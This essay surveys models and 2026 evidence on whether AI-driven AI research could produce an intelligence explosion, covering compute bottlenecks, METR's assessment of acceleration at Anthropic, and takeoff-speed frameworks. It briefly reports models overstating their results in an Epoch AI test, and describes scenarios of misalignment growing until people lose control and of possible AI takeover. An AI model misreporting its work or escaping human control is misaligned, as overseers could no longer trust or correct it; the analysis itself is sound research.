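Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If it is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, λ is multiplied by labour's share of research. With a share of half, the λ of 0.7 in the earlier example falls to 0.35, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.85. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to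 find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

They tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover parts of 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

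The result depended on how they described an experiment. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments become more expensive as the models grow, and the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

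The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this does not relieve the bottleneck, because the same algorithms improve the largest models and researchers still have to test ideas at that scale. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of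 the compute would slow them by only 40 percent, which suggests that they can learn a good deal from small experiments. But these researchers had not worked under those conditions.

Fixed compute might limit progress in another way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, progress at a fixed scale would eventually stall. But the pattern may instead reflect what developers looked for, since they expected ever larger computers and had little reason to seek algorithms for small ones.

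### The part that stays slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives a simpler version of the bottleneck argument. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If the 80 percent took no time, the project would take 20 days, so it can never be more than 5 times as fast.

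Making AI a hundred times as fast at the same 80 percent of the work raises the overall speedup only to 4.8 times. Extending the original tenfold improvement to 90 percent of the work raises it more, to 5.3 times. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise treats AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, as well as its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

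The law describes a single jump in speed. For research to keep accelerating, each generation of AI must take over some work its predecessor couldn't do. If the automated share rises from 80 to 90 to 95 percent, the maximum speed-up rises from 5 to 10 to 20 times. This is why Davidson and colleagues still get explosive growth in a model with bottlenecks, if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

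If AI's progress spreads too slowly from one research task to others, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, AI might quickly improve the code that runs on chips, because a computer can easily check whether new code is faster. But if the code already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, AI can at most double that performance. Research would then slow down again unless AI also became good at something harder to check, such as designing a new kind of model.

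### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion has three premises, all of which assume that nothing such as a disaster or a ban intervenes:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. If it does, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

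Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will build human-level AI with a method they can improve further, such as a learning algorithm. Human reproduction also creates intelligence, but parents cannot adjust it to get a more intelligent child each time. Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, and he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. This is a reason to expect smaller or slower improvements, but there is much less reason to think that improvement would stop just at the human level, so the objection weakens the third premise more than the second.

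Chalmers's argument requires that an increase in a designer's intelligence produce at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the system it designs. He points to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose advantage in intelligence over an average person was modest compared with the difference in what they could design. But Turing worked when computer science had hardly begun and easy discoveries were still plentiful, so his example doesn't address Thorstad's worry that progress gets harder as those discoveries are used up.

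He has good evidence that depletion happens. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by greatly increasing its spending.

These cases show that β in the research equation is above zero, but an explosion can still happen if λ is larger than β. Thorstad's own semiconductor example illustrates this. Over 43 years, at one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled more than 21 times. Keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. The research return was therefore about 5, well above the threshold, even though research productivity fell steeply.

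Chips did not design their successors, so their improvement did not set off an intelligence explosion. The figure also measures chip capacity, which Thorstad would not accept as a measure of intelligence. He asks what it could mean for AI to have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. The economic models partly avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, but anyone using them must then show how much efficiency contributes to research.

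Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a few suggestive considerations cannot justify predicting growth like that, especially as many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off. This argument is persuasive against Bostrom's model but less so against a milder version of Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, so steady exponential growth would be enough for the milder version if two decades counts as "soon after".

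### Power, bandwidth and the limits of software

Physical limits guarantee that any explosion ends. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to use these limits to prove that runaway growth cannot happen at all. They start from the familiar threshold of r = 1, above which capability reaches infinity by a fixed date.

They then look for limits on the rate of growth. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature, a data centre that draws one gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, and real chips fall far short of that. Cooling, memory and network bandwidth impose tighter limits. If these limits together keep capability from rising by more than five units a year, it can rise by at most fifty in ten years, however strong the feedback loop is.

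Better algorithms get more capability out of the same electricity, so a power limit stops runaway growth only if algorithms have a limit as well. Jafari and colleagues assume such a limit by treating useful research effort, including gains in efficiency, as capped by the energy supply. Their standard measure of capability also cannot become infinite, whatever the power supply, because it tracks how close a model's errors on fixed benchmarks come to the lowest possible level.

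Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much software could improve before reaching its limit. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI system that could fully automate AI research took 10^28 operations, people would be 10,000 times as efficient at learning as the AI. Human learning isn't optimal either, since people live only a few decades and spend much of that time on other things. They conclude that software could improve by between six and sixteen factors of ten, and they admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

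AI could change a great deal before reaching a limit that distant. Their simulations include the limit and hold compute fixed, yet still give about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten.

### The numbers that would settle it

Measurement can't settle how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs or what should count as intelligence, but most of the other disagreements are about measurable quantities.

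| Dispute | Number that would settle it | Current estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Do better algorithms outpace the rising difficulty of research? | The research return, λ/β: above or below 1 | Cunningham and colleagues: about 1. Davidson and Houlden: 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Does today's AI help research enough to sustain acceleration? | Extra research effort per point on the capabilities index | Cunningham and colleagues: about 9 percent, with roughly 15 needed |
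| Can AI labour replace experiments? | Elasticity of substitution: above or below 1 | Whitfill and Wu: 2.58 or about zero, depending on the model |
| How much of the work will stay slow? | Share of research time that AI cannot shorten, and how fast it falls | No reliable figure |
| How soon would software reach its limits? | Possible gain in efficiency on fixed hardware | Davidson and Houlden: 6 to 16 factors of ten |

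AI companies have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The best test of the dispute over experiments would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

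## What the evidence of 2026 shows about self-improvement

Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this missing data during 2026. Much of it concerns the code and machine time used in their research, which are easy to count but only loosely related to progress. Tests of whether AI can do research well are more informative. The most direct evidence is the speed at which a company's models improve, and in November METR published a measurement of that speed at Anthropic.

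### Code and agent hours

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from a few percent before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports these figures and adds that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing.

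OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures running time, with 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, including activity by agents that other agents started. Hours spent on dead ends count as much in this total as hours that produce something useful.

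OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began keeping track in January 2025. But its compute had grown a great deal over the same period, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI the company would have lived with the errors rather than spend four years on them.

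### What eight times the code is worth

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research an Anthropic researcher does if code output rises eightfold. His simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that it was one half and that AI helps only with code. Research output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or 2.83. The multiplier would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70 percent.

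The model also assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Surprisingly, this hardly matters. If other work is a bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding and turn to the bottleneck. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding extremely productive. If code can easily replace other work, researchers code for longer, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel, but Kwa shows that they do so only because eight happens to be close to e², or 7.4. The same equations applied to the newer 45-fold figure give a much wider range:

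| Elasticity between code and other work | Gain per hour of coding, if code rises 8-fold | Research output, if code rises 8-fold | Research output, if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The larger figure is therefore harder to interpret, even before asking whether the filing counted code in the same way as the June article.

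Kwa then considers why a line of code might be worth less than it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, which puts research output at about twice its old level. Researchers may also write code just because it has become easy. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

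Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Research and development as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested estimating the overall speedup by raising the gain in labour to the power 0.55, which turns 2.5 into about 1.7. So eight times the code might make research about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the 50 percent share for coding rests on little more than the typical guess of the people he asked.

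Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely. People also judge their own speed poorly. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They used much weaker models and had less practice with them, so the finding that AI slowed developers down no longer applies, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to discount the poll.

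### Can AI do the hard parts of research?

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Real training runs don't speed up by these amounts, because the result depends on how slow the original code was, but the comparison with a human is still fair because the task is the same.

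Models also do well on more open-ended problems if there is a score to aim for. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0 percent, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, to 100 percent, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

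Deciding what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's idea or the human's was better. It preferred the idea from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

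The two results together are less impressive than the first alone. A model that wins 64 percent of the time when the human is wrong, and 20 percent when the human is right, wins more than half of all decisions only if researchers are wrong in over two-thirds of them. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is more useful, because both models were tested on the same moments.

The performance of AI agents inside OpenAI is similarly uneven. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in the six months before September. Citing the company's November update, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They handled 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks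 involving inference, the running of trained models.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26 percent had taken no time, all the research and development together would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up must come mostly from work that people still lead with AI's help.

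The weakest results come from tests of invention and judgement. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported such a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

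*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 capability update, reports the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was worth choosing.

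Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas arrive years apart. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal while people go on supplying the ideas. This argument supports a faster pace, but it doesn't show that the pace would keep rising. Once AI does everything else quickly, choosing a direction remains slow and limits the pace. Anthropic has already had a similar problem with code, where human review became a bottleneck when AI began to write so much of it.

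The word "self" is also questionable. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not built one. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. On a broader definition that includes partly automated research, RSI is under way at both companies. But the company is then the thing improving itself, with its staff, money and chips as well as its models, and someone has to decide to fund each new round of improvement.

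### METR inside Anthropic

To study whether better AI is arriving sooner, which none of these tests measures, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny summarises the work in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

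METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate.

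Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A speed-up of 1.1 would be barely noticeable. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

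METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The reasons for that guess are mostly secret. Under the terms of the visit, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.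 Still, readers can partly check the 1.9 against published scores, but they have to take the 80 percent on trust.

Critics have asked whether Anthropic's figures serve its commercial interest. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company published its unaudited June figures days after filing to go public. Investors like to hear that a company's product speeds up its own development. METR's finding is less open to this objection because METR drew its own conclusions, although it relied on Anthropic's data.

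Anthropic also has a reason to report a low number. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic acknowledged in a private version of the same report that a speed-up of more than a factor of 2 was plausible.

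### A single speed-up or the start of several

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation for METR's finding. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025 and improved at a steady rate afterwards. This may be because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If coding agents had doubled the rate a second time, the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

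Public data fit this explanation well. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The explanation is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view of what has kept progress fast since then, but the evidence for that view is in the part Anthropic removed. OpenAI's progress could provide a test. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reasoning training and now uses coding agents heavily, so a second speed-up would be hard to explain without those agents.

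A large jump could also account for part of the measured speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump alone, because their scores continue to climb faster than the old trend. Someone using only public models could argue that there was only a jump. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

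If METR's central estimate is right and the speed-up stays constant at 1.9-fold, progress follows the same curve in less time, so what would have taken 19 years takes ten. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the speed-up. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, seven points correspond to a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, so the old pace was equivalent to about two triplings a year and the new one to about four. Both are exponential growth. Growth would be super-exponential only if the speed-up multiple kept rising.

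The table shows how many years' worth of progress at the old pace Anthropic would make in three cases. In the first, the yearly multiple falls from 1.9 to 1.4, 1.2 and then 1. In the second, it stays at 1.9. In the third, it grows by a factor of 1.9 every year.

| Years since the speed-up began | Multiple fades | Multiple stays at 1.9 | Multiple keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
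| 2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 25.4 |

METR has data for the first row.

Longer records don't settle the matter either, and no finite record could prove that growth was singular. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to early data on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Three of the measures had clearly sped up, and the best description of those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. That suggests a single change of pace, but several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

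All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR's capability update shows a similar pattern. The length of checkable tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially, even with the much longer tasks METR has added, but models lag behind on work that needs judgement.

Progress on everyday research may be slower still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap could just mean that real work is messier than a test, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the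 trends predicted. If that finding is right, part of the speed-up that METR measured may not reach the work that produces the next model.

Cotra's argument points towards a larger effect of AI than the figure of 1.9. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so to double the overall pace through algorithms alone, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in Cotra's model their labour must speed up by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that the speedup must be four to nine times. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, the speedup must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff informally report.

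So even a steady 1.9 would require AI to help more every year. If its help stopped growing, the pace would drift back down.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring is far below Cotra's ten for the autumn. Part of the difference may reflect real change between the two seasons. The table below estimates how much faster AI would make overall progress, based on Anthropic's code output in each quarter. It applies Kwa's square root to code output to get research output per person, then uses Cotra's assumptions about compute. It does not correct for long-winded code or for discoveries getting harder.

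| Quarter | Code per engineer, against the pre-AI level | Research output per person | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–1.2 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Second of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Third of 2026 | 45 | 6.7 | 1.8–2.1 |

The last column rises, as it would in the early part of super-exponential growth. The rise also fits METR's judgement that causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. But the largest step depends entirely on the 45-fold figure, which counts lines of code, the least reliable of the measures. If the code Anthropic's engineers generated over the summer wasn't needed, the trend disappears.

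METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Repeating the measurement in October 2027 would be a better guide than either table. In the three cases above, the pace over the latest twelve months would then be 1.4, 1.9 or 3.6 times the old pace. If the new estimate had the same proportional uncertainty as the present one, a result of 3.6 would have an interval of about 2.8 to 5.3, which would show that the multiple had risen above 1.9. A result of 1.4 would have an interval of about 1.1 to 2.1, which includes 1.9, so METR could not tell a fading speed-up from a steady one.

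## How gradual improvement could become a rapid takeoff

Research that speeds up a little every month, without any sudden jump, can still take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height. The post discusses Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

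### Two ways to time a takeoff

Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, because that determines how people could respond. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes to days, too short for people to do much beyond what they had already prepared.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead measures takeoff by world economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. At today's growth of roughly 3 percent a year, output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version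 of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. AI that raises growth to 50 percent a year should therefore arrive before AI that raises it to 100 percent, probably by some years.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people at any work and its output triples every year. Here human output stays at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
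|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output grew by even 1 percent a year. It then doubles in the fifth year alone, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Bostrom would call it moderate by length alone. If a law were proposed in year 1, when AI produced less than 4 percent as much as people did, and took three years to pass, AI would be producing as much as people by the time the law came into force.

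Economic output may also react late, because a company could build superintelligence before AI had changed much outside its laboratory. The takeoff would then show up in growth figures only when it was too late to respond. Bostrom's measure avoids this problem, but nobody can apply it with certainty until the takeoff is over.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 public debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI system could far outpace the rest of the world. Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought a single system could pull far ahead by improving itself. One of his arguments, drawn from evolution, was that human brains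 are biologically close to those of chimpanzees, yet only humans built a civilisation, so a small change in design may greatly increase ability.

Christiano later answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so no selection pressure had developed it earlier. AI companies do aim for useful abilities and make the easy improvements along the way, which leaves fewer for one system to discover all at once.

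The way AI has progressed so far fits Hanson and Christiano better. Several companies have models of similar strength, and AI began to speed up research well before it could do the research alone. But Hanson's timescale of decades or centuries looks much less likely. In March 2025, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cited Christiano for the view that a slow ramp was more likely and might give people a chance to intervene. By November 2026, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is consistent with his 2018 argument, because a takeoff that is slow by his test can still finish within a few years.

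### From human pace to machine pace

Ord describes a route from gradual to rapid progress that needs no leap. It has four phases:

1. **Human pace.** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. **Rising growth rate.** AI does more and more of the research, and the time from one generation to the next falls. Growth is super-exponential.
3. **Machine pace.** AI does all the research and generation times have reached their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
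4. **Levelling off.** Capability approaches a ceiling.

Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability and takes humans twelve months to develop. Once AI starts to help, each generation takes three-quarters as long as the last, down to a minimum of one month. Capability can rise to at most a billion times its starting level.

| Year since AI began to help | Generations completed | Growth in capability that year |
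|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 256-fold |
| 4 | 12 | about 4,100-fold |
| 5 | about 7, then levelling off | about 120-fold |

The first year looks like any year before it. The third year, near the end of the rising-growth phase, is when people would be most likely to think they were living through a singularity. Anyone who expected that year to resemble the second would be wrong by a factor of 64. The fourth year is faster still, but the pace is steady by then, so a forecaster who had measured it could again predict capability, though not necessarily its consequences.

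Outsiders would see capability rise in sudden jumps. If the company released its best model every six months, the releases at months 18, 24, 30 and 36 would have 4, 8, 64 and 2,048 times the starting capability. Ord warns that jumps of this size would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate strength. A lead would also matter more, because a rival three months behind would have only an eighth of the leader's capability at machine pace, compared with 84 percent at human pace.

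An intelligence explosion could stop far short of perfect intelligence. Ord suggests that growth could end at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, so two explosions could reach very different levels.

### Anthropic's three futures

The three futures Anthropic set out in June 2026 differ mainly in how far AI gets along this route. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but expects large changes even if it happens. For example, in the first weeks of one security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, so many that fixing them became the bottleneck.

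In the second future, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes the industry is probably heading toward this future.

The third is full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, people mostly check the work, and the supply of computing power determines the pace. Rare cases of misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, could become more common with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic admits it has no good intuitions about what this world would look like, which is close to the prediction sense of "singularity".

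In the second future, human decisions set a minimum generation time. If people need a month per generation to choose a direction and review the results, no amount of AI labour can make a generation shorter than a month. Only the third future removes that minimum, and a company could reach it without ever deciding to if its staff approved slightly larger batches of work each month.

Klainerman doubts that anyone is close to the third future and compares it with the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts, but a reaction that works alone can fail when other compounds are present. Similarly, improving parts of an AI system under human direction doesn't show that the parts could keep improving one another on their own. This is a good reason to doubt that full RSI is near, but it matters less for the second future, where people supply whatever is missing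 and progress can still be very fast.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he expected the experience to feel "impressive but manageable". He described progress as a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and said people soon treat each new wonder as routine. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

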